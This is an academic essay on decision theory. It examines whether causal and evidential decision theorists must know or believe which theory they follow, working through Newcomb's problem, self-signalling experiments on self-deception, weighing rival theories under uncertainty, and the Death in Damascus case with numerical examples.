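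He could try to learn more about her beliefs by selling her a small bet. A ticket pays $1 if the closed box is full, and she gets her money back if she takes both boxes. If she will pay up to 99 cents, she must think that taking one box is strong evidence that the closed box is full. An EDT agent who believes that the contents are already fixed would pay this price. So would a CDT agent who believes that taking one box retroactively fills the closed box. The price she will pay therefore shows how strongly she connects the act with the money, but not whether she thinks the act causes the money to be there.

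The observer could ask the agent which theory she follows, study how she reasons, or read her source code if she has any. These methods make sense on the mental view, which holds that following a theory is a fact about what goes on inside the agent. On a strictly behavioural view, an agent that never faces a Newcomb-type case might follow CDT and EDT equally, with no further fact about which one she really follows. That is a good reason to prefer the mental view, at least when "following CDT" means calculating as CDT directs.

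An agent's choices reveal its preferences more easily than its decision theory. Someone who likes tea reveals that taste every morning by choosing tea, but an agent may follow CDT without ever making a choice that reveals it.

### Learning what one prefers from what one does

The tea drinker knows what she likes, but people are often unsure what they like. Max H objected that this uncertainty is a normal part of human deliberation, so an account that leaves it out may not apply to minds like ours.

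Suppose a woman has to order today for a dinner next month, and has never eaten oysters. Her credence that she will like them is 0.7. They will be worth 10 to her if she does and −5 if she doesn't, while soup is certain to be worth 6. The oysters have an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, so she orders the soup. Her credence about her own taste is a premise about what the oysters would cause, just as a credence about whether they will be fresh would be. Her overall preference for ordering the soup results from the calculation, and she doesn't have to look it up.

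CDT can easily handle uncertainty about one's tastes when it is uncertainty about consequences. It is harder to interpret cases where people choose an act because of what they would learn about themselves from it.

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people do this. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told the students about a supposed inborn heart condition that shortens life and shows up in how exercise changes a person's tolerance for cold. They told some students that people with increased tolerance after exercise live longer, and others that people with decreased tolerance do. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, add that the experimenters supported the story with charts of lifespans, and that the medical facility where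 the study took place made it more believable. Each student then pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and repeated the cold-water test.

Most of the students changed their tolerance in the direction they had heard was a sign of a healthy heart. Exercise or practice alone can't easily explain this, because both groups had done the same things but had heard that opposite changes were good signs. Changing how long they held an arm in the water couldn't cure an inborn condition, and at most could give them a more pleasing test result.

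When asked, most students denied that they had tried to change their tolerance. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them believed they hadn't tried but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele (1998) argues in *Real Self-Deception* that the second belief is unnecessary. A student's desire for a healthy heart, and his belief that a change in tolerance would be a sign of one, can lead him to hold on longer without believing, at any level, that he is trying to. Mele compares him to Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love but sincerely thinks that she only wants to be a lawyer.

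Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that Mele's account requires motivation to do a lot. Whatever makes the student hold on longer must track both how long he would have lasted naturally and how long he now has to last. It also produces the evidence, whereas ordinary wishful thinking only interprets existing evidence. This is a fair point about the mechanism, although a mechanism could track these times without being a belief. On either account, the student's motive is in the background in Pettit and Smith's sense, because it helps explain how long he kept his arm in the water but he did not knowingly use it as a premise.

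### The self-signalling model

Bodner and Prelec first presented a model of this kind of behaviour in 1995, and Mijović-Prelec and Prelec restate it. The model begins with a characteristic, θ (theta), that matters to the person. She can't find it out by introspection, but her actions might reveal it. In the cold-water experiment, θ is how sensitive the student really is to cold. The person's current self-image is a set of credences p(θ) about the value of θ, and v(θ) is how much pleasure or pain she would feel on discovering its true value.

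When she chooses an option x, two things happen. She gets the ordinary utility of the outcome, u(x, θ°), where θ° is her actual characteristic. She also sees what she has chosen and updates her self-image from p(θ) to p(θ | x). The change in how good her self-image makes her feel is the *diagnostic utility* of the choice:

Σ v(θ) p(θ | x) − Σ v(θ) p(θ)

The second sum is the same for every option, so it can't affect which option is best, and the model drops it. The total is

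V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ | x)

where λ (lambda) is the weight that the person gives to news about herself.

*A Response to Prelec* includes the case of an ex-smoker who is considering a single cigarette. The following numbers are invented to show how the model treats her. Her willpower, θ, is either strong or weak, with a credence of 0.5 in each. Discovering that it is strong would be worth 10 to her, and discovering that it is weak would be worth 0. The cigarette itself is worth 4 if her willpower is weak and −1 if it is strong, because in that case she no longer enjoys smoking. Abstaining is worth 0 in itself, and λ is 1.

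Suppose that her willpower is weak, and that she interprets her actions as if people chose only for the sake of the outcome. On that assumption, someone with strong willpower would abstain and someone with weak willpower would smoke, so she expects to conclude that she is strong if she abstains and weak if she smokes. Smoking is worth 4 + 0 and abstaining is worth 0 + 10, so she abstains and wrongly concludes that she has strong willpower.

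Now suppose she understands her own motive. She realises that she would abstain to get the good news even if her willpower were weak, so abstaining is no longer evidence that it is strong. If she abstains, her credence that it is strong stays at 0.5, and her self-image is worth 5. Smoking would still reveal that her willpower is weak, because someone with strong willpower has no reason to smoke.

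| What she does | Value of the outcome | Value of her self-image afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Abstains, and takes this at face value | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Abstains, and understands her motive | 0 | 5 | 5 |

She still abstains, although abstaining no longer makes her think better of herself. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a similar result for self-deceptive statements. People who are aware that they are deceiving themselves find their own statements less convincing, but may feel compelled to go on making them. In their experiment, people judged how well they were doing in a competitive categorisation task. Confidence was highest among moderate self-deceivers, who the researchers presume were unaware of their self-deception.

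In the model, the ex-smoker's actual willpower, θ°, affects her choice through the value of the cigarette, even though she doesn't know how much willpower she has. Her *credences* about her willpower also affect her choice, through the value of her self-image. This is a counterexample to any claim that people's beliefs about their own characters and preferences never enter into their choices. But her credences matter because she cares about what she will learn. If λ were 0, the self-image term would vanish and she would smoke.

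A CDT agent could behave as the model describes, though the conditional credence p(θ | x) may make the model look like EDT, which also treats acts as evidence. Suppose a student in the cold-water experiment expects holding on to bring him relief worth 8 and pain worth 5. Holding on causes the relief, even though it does nothing for his heart, so CDT can recommend it. If he cared only about having a healthy heart, CDT would give him no reason to put up with any extra pain. The experiment can't show whether the students wanted relief or a healthy heart, so it can't show that they were following EDT.

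Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment is closer to the prisoner's dilemma between twins. They gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about what kind of voter decides the margin in an election. A student's vote had the same causal impact under both theories, but only one allowed her to think that like-minded people would vote if she did. Students given that theory were more likely to say they would vote. This may be evidential reasoning, but Quattrone and Tversky describe the students as able to imagine that they could *induce* others to vote. A student who imagined this was making a causal mistake, and CDT would have recommended voting given her mistaken belief.

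Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, distinguish intervening from observing. A student who deliberately keeps his arm in the water is intervening, so the extra seconds are no evidence about his heart. He can deceive himself if he regards those seconds as something he merely observed. They hypothesised that people can do this only when a situation is vague enough to allow either description, and tested this in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. If they are right, the self-deceived student misunderstands what he is doing, and his behaviour is poor evidence about which decision theory he would follow if he understood it.

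An agent could also care about what its choice reveals about its decision theory. Suppose Omar takes pride in being an evidential decision theorist, and confirming that he is one would give him pleasure worth $1,500. He believes that taking one box will make him sure of it and that taking both will force him to stop believing it. His credence that the closed box is full is still 0.3. Taking one box is now worth $300,000 + $1,500 = $301,500, and taking both is worth $301,000. Because the pleasure is a consequence of the act, one-boxing is worth $500 more whether the box is full or empty. Omar therefore becomes sure that he follows EDT, even though he took one box because CDT's calculation favored it.

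## What if an agent is unsure which theory it follows, or should follow?

Omar calculated as CDT prescribes but came away mistakenly sure that he was an evidential decision theorist. Someone else might know exactly how she makes her choices and still wonder whether she should make them that way. Max H's point that people are often unsure about their decision theory covers both cases, but only someone unsure which theory is *correct* has to choose between rules.

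Suppose an agent calculates as CDT directs but is only 60% confident that it does. In Newcomb's problem, it treats this doubt like any other uncertainty when calculating expected utility. The doubt affects how much the agent expects to win, but the agent still takes both boxes because it is still following CDT.

A second agent could have the same credences about the boxes, the predictor and its own habits, but doubt whether CDT is correct. If it uses the same credence about the closed box for both acts, the expected payoff is $1,000 higher for taking both boxes. If it uses a different credence for each act, as EDT directs, the expected payoff is $979,000 higher for taking one box. The agent can't work out which comparison to act on by learning more about its own habits.

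Nell, who believed that she followed CDT, could quickly go from doubting which theory she follows to doubting which she should follow. Suppose a friend checks her worksheet and shows her that she has been doing EDT's calculation. She then knows which theory she has been using, but she still has to decide whether to correct the calculation or stop calling herself a causal decision theorist.

### Why a rule can't be only a premise

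An agent free of both doubts might reason like this: "I follow CDT. CDT recommends taking both boxes. So I should take both boxes."

The conclusion doesn't follow. "I follow CDT" describes the agent, and together with the second premise it supports a prediction that the agent will take both boxes. To conclude that it should take both boxes, the agent needs a further premise, that it should do whatever its own theory recommends. But that premise would justify any rule that anyone happened to follow, including Ruth's rule of settling everything by the alphabet. The argument works better if the agent replaces "I follow CDT" with "CDT is the correct theory", and then the argument no longer depends on which theory the agent follows.

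Even the repaired argument ends in a belief about what to do. The agent could accept that it should take both boxes and still not take them, much as Carroll's tortoise accepted the premises of an argument without drawing the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes regresses that are objectionable in themselves from regresses that reveal some other fault in a theory. Here the other fault is the assumption that a rule can function as another premise.

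An agent follows CDT by acting on CDT's recommendations. Working out those recommendations is not enough, because an EDT agent can do that too, just as a chess player can work out her opponent's best move.

### Deciding how to decide

A cautious agent might want to examine every rule it uses, and so choose its decision rule before using it. But it would need some way to choose, and it would want to examine that too.

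Economists ran into this regress when they tried to model the time and effort that thinking takes. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, imagines an agent that can have $100 for certain or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. The agent can read the number and knows what a prime is. In one sense it has all the information it needs, but it doesn't know which option pays more.

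An example with invented figures shows how the problem grows. If the agent's credence that the number is prime is 0.5, the gamble is worth $100, the same as the sure thing. Testing the number first would let the agent pick the better option every time, for an average of $150 minus the cost of the test. Suppose the agent thinks the test is equally likely to take $20 or $120 worth of effort. Testing is then worth $150 − $70 = $80 on average, so the agent should just take the $100. But perhaps the agent can buy a $5 manual that reveals the test's cost in advance. It would then run the test if the cost was $20, for an average of $130, and otherwise take the $100, so buying the manual is worth ($130 + $100)/2 − $5 = $110. The agent may also have to consider whether the manual is reliable, and whether to look for reviews of manuals before buying one.

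Any set of options O comes with some uncertainty U(O) about how good they are, and that uncertainty creates further options, D(U(O)), for reducing it. The regress stops if there is a set of options for which O = D(U(O)), so that every way of looking into the options is already among them. Lipman proves that such a set exists, given a limit on how much a single computation can reveal. Going up through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on usually isn't enough to reach it, because a procedure could look into one question from every level in turn. Such a procedure belongs to no finite level, so Lipman has to continue the sequence past all of them.

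The agent doesn't have to work through this sequence itself. Lipman says explicitly that the modeller uses the sequence to build a full description of the agent's options as the agent sees them. He then assumes that the agent takes the option it perceives as best, without first choosing to decide that way.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the regress makes choice impossible. It is less helpful to a person who bought the manual, read no reviews and wants to know whether she stopped in the right place. Lin (2014) observes that people do stop at some finite point in daily life, and takes the problem to be explaining what would make stopping rational. Lipman's theorem also doesn't help with the choice between CDT and EDT, because it leaves open whether an agent perceives an option as best for what it would cause or for the news it would bring.

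### A regress in Newcomb's problem itself

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can solve Newcomb's problem because nobody can understand it. To face the problem, an agent must believe that a predictor has forecast how many boxes it will take. The forecast must be about how many boxes the agent takes when it believes that a predictor has forecast how many boxes it will take, because an agent that had never heard of any forecast would have no reason to leave $1,000 behind, and taking both boxes would be trivially correct. But this description again contains the phrase "how many boxes it will take", which needs the same clarification, so they conclude that a full description of the problem would be infinitely long.

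If they are right, an agent can't even face Newcomb's problem without an endless series of beliefs about its own beliefs. Burgess, among others, defends the problem's legitimacy against them in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*.

The most direct reply is that one can refer to a choice without describing it completely. Suppose the predictor forecast what the agent would do in this room at noon on Tuesday. The agent will believe at that time that there has been a forecast, but the phrase "what I do at noon on Tuesday" picks out the choice without listing the beliefs that accompany it. Maitzen and Wilson say that "Those circumstances!" is no answer to their question. They would be right if nothing else fixed which circumstances the speaker meant, but a time and a place do.

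A programmer could set this up in an afternoon. She writes a few sentences in a text file, describing the boxes and explaining that a copy of the program has already read the file and that the copy's answer determined what went into the closed box. She runs the program on the file once, fills the box or leaves it empty based on its answer, and runs the program again.

Maitzen and Wilson also consider an objector who drops the predictor and states the problem using conditional credences alone. They answer that a credence conditional on taking one box is undefined unless the agent gives some probability to taking one box, and that a rational agent would give it none unless it already had the conditional credence. That would be a serious difficulty if the agent had to acquire its credences one at a time. But it can have them all together:

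| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

This agent is 50% confident that it will take one box and, given that it does, 0.495/0.5 = 99% confident that the closed box is full. The predictor's track record could justify the 99%. The 50% might come from the agent's doubt about whether it follows CDT or EDT. So the agent needs a way to refer to its own choice, but not an account of how it will make that choice.

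### Weighing one theory against another

An agent that has to follow some rule could still follow one that takes account of its doubts about CDT and EDT. Nozick proposed such a rule in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). His agent gives one weight to CDT's value for an act and another to EDT's, and adds them up. If w is the weight on CDT and 1 − w the weight on EDT, the total for an act A is

W(A) = w × U(A) + (1 − w) × V(A)

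In Newcomb's problem, where p is the agent's credence that the closed box is full, this gives

- One box: w × $1,000,000p + (1 − w) × $990,000
- Two boxes: w × ($1,000,000p + $1,000) + (1 − w) × $11,000

The weighted value of taking one box exceeds that of taking both by (1 − w) × $979,000 − w × $1,000, where w is the weight on CDT. This is positive as long as w is below 979/980, or about 0.999. An agent that gives CDT 99 times as much weight as EDT therefore still takes one box.

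According to *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021), Nozick held that both theories have normative force, and that the weights measure how much force each has. In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, MacAskill (2016) instead makes w the agent's credence that CDT is the correct theory. The arithmetic is the same, but only MacAskill's weights represent uncertainty about which theory is correct.

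MacAskill and colleagues use two variations on Newcomb's problem to argue against the view that an agent should do what the correct theory recommends, whatever the agent believes about it. In each, a 99% reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expects the agent to take only that box.

| Contents of the other box | What EDT prefers | What CDT prefers |
|---|---|---|
| $980,000 | Neither act | Two boxes, by $980,000 |
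| Nothing | One box, by $980,000 | Neither act |

An agent unsure which theory is correct can take only the closed box or both boxes. On either theory, it loses nothing by taking both when the other box holds $980,000 and only the closed one when the other box is empty. Both choices seem obvious, but on each theory the two options are equally good in one of the cases, so neither theory alone can explain why both seem obvious.

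They also imagine that the boxes hold doses of a cure for a fatal disease, one dose in the clear box and either ten or none in the closed one. Before choosing, the agent can pay $5 for a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct and applies it to this case. The $5 is a waste by the standards of both CDT and EDT, since the agent could immediately take both boxes, as CDT recommends, or only the closed one, as EDT recommends. Yet refusing to buy the book looks reckless with so many lives at stake. A strict causal decision theorist can still refuse and say that the book only seems worth buying because we are treating ignorance about rationality like ignorance about the world, and the real disagreement is over whether we should.

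In the case with the cure, EDT favours one box by 8.8 lives, and CDT favours two boxes by one life. If an agent is 99% sure of CDT and weighs each theory's margin by her confidence in it, she will take both boxes, since 0.99 × 1 is more than 0.01 × 8.8. EDT's margin would have to be 11.25 times as large to change this. It would be that large if 1,025 similar people elsewhere faced similar choices and her taking one box raised the probability that each of them did so by one percentage point. CDT's margin would stay at one life because she has no causal influence on what the others do. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct.

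MacAskill's earlier paper presented weighing as a source of new arguments *for* CDT. He used it to explain away some intuitions that seem to count against one theory or the other. This is consistent with the later paper, because the earlier one is about which theory to believe and the later one is about what to do while uncertain.

Adding the two values makes sense only if they are on the same scale. People who weigh moral theories struggle with this, because a theory of rights doesn't specify how many units of welfare a broken promise is worth. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is easier for decision theories. CDT and EDT use different probabilities, but both apply them to the agent's own values for outcomes, so a life saved has the same value in either sum. The problem is harder if the utilities have to come from the agent's preferences, because no single agent's preferences fit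 both theories. For that case, they use a general representation theorem by the philosopher James Joyce to build both scales from judgments on which the theories agree.

This settles the value of outcomes, but a causal decision theorist might still dispute the exchange rate between reasons. Suppose she thinks a dollar of good news, if EDT is correct, is a much weaker reason than a dollar of good effects, if CDT is correct, and gives it a thousandth of the weight. Taking one box is then favored only if w is below 979/1,979, or about 0.49, so an agent 90% sure of CDT takes both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues reply that no fixed exchange rate would matter in an infinite universe with infinitely many similar agents, though that depends on a disputed method for comparing infinite totals. In Newcomb's original problem, which involves one person and some money, the answer still depends on the exchange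 rate, and neither theory specifies what it should be.

One rival to the weighing rule, *My Favourite Theory*, tells an agent to act on whichever decision theory it thinks most likely to be correct. An agent that is 90% sure of CDT takes one box if it weighs the theories at the ordinary exchange rate, and both boxes if it follows *My Favourite Theory*. It might be unsure which rule to use, and want a third rule for weighing the two. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this seems to lead to an infinite regress. They call it a major challenge and assume it can be solved.

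An agent that is unsure which decision theory is correct must still use some rule to turn its credences in those theories into a choice, and it won't have weighed that rule against others. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of CDT but takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because it adds up the value each theory assigns to an option, weighted by its credence in that theory. Its belief that CDT is probably correct is a premise about decision theories, and it affects the choice. But the agent doesn't follow CDT, and the rule it does follow, the weighted sum, isn't among its premises.

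### Advice for agents who don't know their own minds

An agent can't write out the weighted sum unless it knows its own credences, including w. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue that nobody knows their own credences perfectly. No one can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358, and in a sudden crisis a person may be unable to tell what she thinks or wants. Following the philosopher Timothy Williamson, they call a condition *luminous* if, whenever it holds, the agent can know that it holds. They deny that an agent's credences, utilities and available acts, which together make up its decision situation, are luminous.

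CDT and EDT can still rank the agent's acts, because their formulas use the credences it has, whether or not it knows what they are. But the agent may accept a bet about its own situation that it is certain to lose. For example, Jane's credence in rain is 0.5, but she is only 50% sure of that. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is anything other than 0.5 and costs her $1 if it is 0.5. The expected value is 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents, so an ordinary expected utility maximiser accepts. Anyone with exactly Jane's credences would lose this bet, whereas they might win a bet on the rain itself.

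Isaacs and Levinstein propose that a theory should use the agent's credences *conditional on its actual decision situation*. If c is the agent's credence function and D is the situation it is really in, it should choose using

c*(X) = c(X | D)

They call a theory that does this self-confident, and CDT and EDT each have a self-confident version. Conditional on Jane's actual situation, her credence in rain is 0.5 with probability 1, so the bet is worth −$1 and she turns it down. The advice depends on her credence, as ordinary advice about a bet on the rain would, but she doesn't have to find out what that credence is.

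They also describe a pair of bets that will cost an ordinary maximiser money whatever her situation. This time Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 ("high") or 0.4 ("low"), and she is 50% sure of each. Each bet costs 25 cents. One pays $1 if it rains and her credence is low, and the other pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is high.

| Jane's actual credence in rain | Her credence that "rain and low" wins | Her credence that "dry and high" wins | What she buys | Result |
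|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.3 | 0.2 | "Rain and low" | Loses 25 cents |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.3 | "Dry and high" | Loses 25 cents |

Jane always buys the bet that cannot win given her own credence. A self-confident Jane would buy the other one. For example, if her credence is high, "dry and high" has a conditional probability of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so she would pay 25 cents for a ticket worth 40.

The formal definition of a decision situation covers only credences, utilities and available acts, but Isaacs and Levinstein add the agent's decision function when they discuss bets. Their proposal therefore extends to bets about which theory an agent follows. Suppose Omar follows ordinary CDT but is 90% sure that he follows EDT, and someone offers him a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if he does follow EDT. Ordinary CDT values the ticket at 90 cents, so he buys it and loses. If he followed self-confident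 CDT instead, he would decline the ticket while still believing it was a bargain. His actual decision theory would affect the advice even though he was wrong about which theory it was.

Self-confident CDT's advice is sometimes easier to work out than ordinary CDT's. Paul is considering a button that would kill all psychopaths. He is fairly sure that he isn't one, but he thinks only a psychopath would press it, and he isn't certain that he even wants psychopaths dead. He would have to find out what he wants before he could apply ordinary CDT, but he can apply the self-confident version by considering each case. Conditional on his wanting them dead, he is probably a psychopath himself, so he shouldn't press. If he would rather they lived, he shouldn't press either.

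The case for using c* is strongest when the agent's acts are independent of the state of the world. A theorem of the statistician I. J. Good then implies that Jane should expect to do at least as well with her conditional credences as with her ordinary ones. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that this guarantee fails when acts and states are connected, as in Newcomb-type cases. They argue that Jane should still use her conditional credences in these cases, because she should expect them to be at least as accurate as her ordinary ones. Self-confident CDT still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since it uses the same credences to evaluate both acts.

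An obvious objection is that an agent can't use advice that depends on facts it doesn't know. A self-confident agent would bet its life for a nickel that it is in its actual situation, and it might well expect to die. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that ordinary theories already have this fault. Someone may be confident of rain without knowing how confident she is, and CDT's advice about a bet on the rain depends on that unknown number. But the two cases don't seem quite alike. The bet on rain looks good to the woman who is confident of rain, and her confidence can lead her to take it even if she can't put a number on it. Jane turns down the bet about her credence while it still looks good to her. An engineer who wanted a robot to win its bets could build it to choose this way, but a person who wants advice has little use for an instruction to condition on a credence she can't identify.

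## Must a CDT agent predict its own choice?

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent can be badly wrong about what it will do and still choose correctly by CDT's standards, because taking both boxes pays more whatever the agent believes about itself. In other problems no act dominates, and the agent's best evidence about the state of the world is its own choice, which it hasn't made yet.

### Death in Damascus

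A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

Gibbard and Harper turned this tale into a decision problem. *Death in Damascus*, a web page that reproduces their wording, traces the story to a 1934 play by Somerset Maugham and supposes that it is much older. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks ago from highly reliable predictions. He dies if and only if the book lists the city he will be in.

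Suppose that the predictions are right 99% of the time whichever city the man chooses, and that he values survival at 1,000 and death at 0.

| | Appointment in Aleppo | Appointment in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

Let q be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the appointment is in Aleppo should then be 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q), or 0.01 + 0.98q. The expected utilities on CDT's formula are:

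- Aleppo: 1,000 × (0.99 − 0.98q) = 990 − 980q
- Damascus: 1,000 × (0.01 + 0.98q) = 10 + 980q

In Newcomb's problem, both values rose with q, and the gap between them stayed at $1,000. Here, one value rises as the other falls. If the man is sure he will go to Aleppo, going there is worth 10 and staying is worth 990. If he is sure he will stay, the figures swap. The two acts are worth the same only when q is 0.5.

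EDT doesn't use q in this case. Given that the man goes to Aleppo, Death is 99% likely to be there, and the same holds for Damascus, so each city is worth 10. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Death in Damascus*, an EDT agent thinks it is doomed either way and picks the city where its last day would be more comfortable, while an updateless agent would want to know how Death decides whom to warn.

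Strictly speaking, CDT's formula contains the man's credence about the appointment, and doesn't contain q either. If he read "Aleppo" on the page, he would stay in Damascus without considering his own habits. But he hasn't seen the page, and his only evidence about it is what he is likely to do.

A credence about where Death will be also commits the man to a credence about his own choice. Anyone who trusts the predictions and has credence p that Death will be in Aleppo is committed to credence q = (p − 0.01)/0.98 in going there himself. So if the man is 79.4% confident that Death will be in Aleppo, he is committed to being 80% confident that he will go there, even if he has never asked himself whether he will.

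### Deliberation in stages

Suppose the man starts with q at 0.8, perhaps because he has usually run from trouble. Going to Aleppo is then worth 206 and staying in Damascus is worth 794, so he leans towards staying. But he now knows that he leans this way, and if he tends to do what he leans towards, 0.8 was too high. He lowers q, and Damascus starts to look less safe.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms built a model of this process in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), and Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, sets out a version of it. At each stage, the agent works out the value of the status quo, which is the average of the acts' expected utilities weighted by its credence that it will perform each one. It then raises its credence in the acts that are better than this average and lowers its credence in those that are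 worse. One rule for doing so is

new credence in A = old credence in A × U(A) / U(status quo)

When q is 0.8, the status quo is worth 0.8 × 206 + 0.2 × 794 = 323.6. The new value of q is therefore 0.8 × 206/323.6, or about 0.509. He recomputes the two expected utilities and applies the rule again.

| Stage | q | Aleppo | Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 206 | 794 |
| After one revision | 0.509 | 491 | 509 |
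| After two revisions | 0.500 | 500 | 500 |

A more cautious rule would take smaller steps but end at the same value of q, because at any other value one city still looks better than the other. But if the man starts out *certain* that he will go to Aleppo, this rule leaves him certain, since multiplying a credence of zero in staying can never make it positive. He would go to Aleppo even while calculating that staying was worth 990 and going was worth 10.

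The 500 in the last row means that, by the man's present view of the appointment book, neither city is a better bet than the other. He still gives himself a 1% chance of surviving, not an even one, because he believes that Death is 99% likely to be wherever he ends up.

A coin might help him, if Death can't predict how it will land. Tossing it to choose a city would give him a real 50% chance of escaping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this option, unlike either city, still maximises expected utility on the supposition that he takes it. Philosophers call such an option *ratifiable*. But a general solution can't rely on coins. As Joyce points out, there might be a penalty for using one, and a person who has tossed a coin can usually ignore the result.

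### The evidence an agent must use before it acts

There is a case for the man acting on his first calculation. With his credence of 0.8, Damascus had the higher expected utility, by 794 to 206, and under CDT an agent should maximise expected utility.

Andy Egan, whose 2007 paper offered several counterexamples to CDT, read the theory roughly as an instruction to do whatever has the best expected outcome on one's initial views about the causal structure of the world. Joyce thinks this conflates two claims. An agent's credences at a given moment settle how it should *evaluate* its acts at that moment, but not whether it should act on that evaluation yet. It should do so only if its credences reflect all the available evidence relevant to what its acts are likely to cause. Evidence is relevant if taking it into account would change the expected utility of some act.

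The man's inclination to stay in Damascus passes this test. It costs him nothing to notice, and noticing it changes both of his figures.

One of Egan's own cases illustrates the reasoning. A would-be assassin has a gun aimed at a bad king. Killing him would be worth 10, missing would be worth −10 because he would have her tortured, and not shooting is worth 0. She belongs to a population in which 30% have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so that they miss. The lesion also makes people bolder, and 70% of people with it shoot, compared with 10% of people without it. Initially, her expected utility for shooting is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so she prefers to shoot. Yet her credence that she will shoot is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28.

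Those two numbers are inconsistent if she thinks she generally does what she prefers. She should become more confident that she will shoot, and so more confident that she has the lesion. Once her credence in the lesion reaches 0.5, shooting has an expected value of zero for her, and she is torn between shooting and not shooting.

Joyce says that how likely the agent then thinks she is to shoot depends on how she sees her own freedom. If she holds fixed what each act would indicate about the lesion and treats her growing inclination to shoot as a discovery about herself, she ends up 60% confident that she will shoot. If she instead holds fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, thinking that she is no exception, she ends up 40% confident. Joyce prefers the second approach but admits that he has no principled argument against the first.

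### Where knowing one's own theory comes in

The assassin's inference from "I prefer to shoot" to "I will probably shoot" needs a link between her preferences and her conduct. So does the man's inference from "Damascus looks better" to "I will probably stay". The belief "I maximise causal expected utility" supplies that link. It is close to the kind of belief we have been looking for, one about the agent's own decision theory that changes the relative values of its acts.

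Under a condition Joyce calls Belief in Rationality, an agent should act on its evaluations only if they are consistent with its being highly confident that it will maximise expected utility. The assassin's first evaluation fails this condition, because shooting has the higher value only as long as she probably won't do it. But the condition requires only consistency, so an agent could satisfy it without having any opinion about decision theory or ever having heard of expected utility.

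Suppose Omar calculates as CDT directs but is convinced that he is an evidential decision theorist. In Damascus, with q at 0.8, he gets 206 and 794, as anyone would. But he thinks he chooses by evidential value, which is 10 for either city, so he doesn't take his own figures as a sign of what he will do. He leaves q at 0.8 and stays in Damascus, untroubled. His false belief made no difference to his deliberation in Newcomb's problem, but here it stops him from revising a credence that a better-informed CDT agent would have revised.

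Omar doesn't need to be told that he follows CDT, though. He might notice from a record of his past decisions that he nearly always does whatever comes out highest on his worksheet, even if he doesn't know that this method is called CDT. Or he might just notice that he has unpacked his bags. Either observation would lead him to start revising q, and he would end at 0.5.

Suppose instead that he knows only that he has fled from danger eight times out of ten. He might have got his initial figure of 0.8 from that record, but it gives him no reason to change the figure as his calculations change. For that, he needs evidence that connects his present leanings with what he will do.

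Joyce also denies that a deliberating agent must match her confidence to a record of this second kind. On his principle of evidential autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, someone who takes herself to be free may, while deliberating, be more or less confident that she will do something than the earlier evidence supports. Deciding to stay gives the man new evidence that he will stay, and this can outweigh the eight times he ran. That seems right for most people, but less so for a man who has firmly resolved to stay ninety times before and run every time, since his resolution is poor evidence that he will stay.

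Some agents couldn't revise q at all. In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, Schwarz grants that one can perhaps imagine an agent that has no access to its own deliberation and learns what it will do only by watching itself do it. If Topper's robot vacuum cleaner faced the Death in Damascus problem, it would calculate once and act on the result. It wouldn't violate Joyce's conditions about evidence by ignoring its leanings, because they aren't available to it as evidence. Schwarz doubts that real agents are like this, or that ideally rational ones would be.

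### What "I follow CDT" predicts when the advice is unstable

Suppose the man in Damascus is certain that he follows CDT and tries to work out from this where he will be tomorrow. If he concludes that he will go to Aleppo, staying is better by 980, so a CDT agent would stay. If he concludes that he will stay, a CDT agent would go. An intermediate probability of going to Aleppo, such as 0.8, doesn't work either, because staying then has the higher expected utility, and an agent certain to maximise expected utility would be certain to stay.

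Ruling out every other credence leaves him with 0.5. Both acts then maximise expected utility, so he can be certain that he will do something CDT permits. But the premise doesn't establish which act that will be. It doesn't directly establish that the chances are even, either, since CDT's formula doesn't include a method for picking between acts with equal expected utility.

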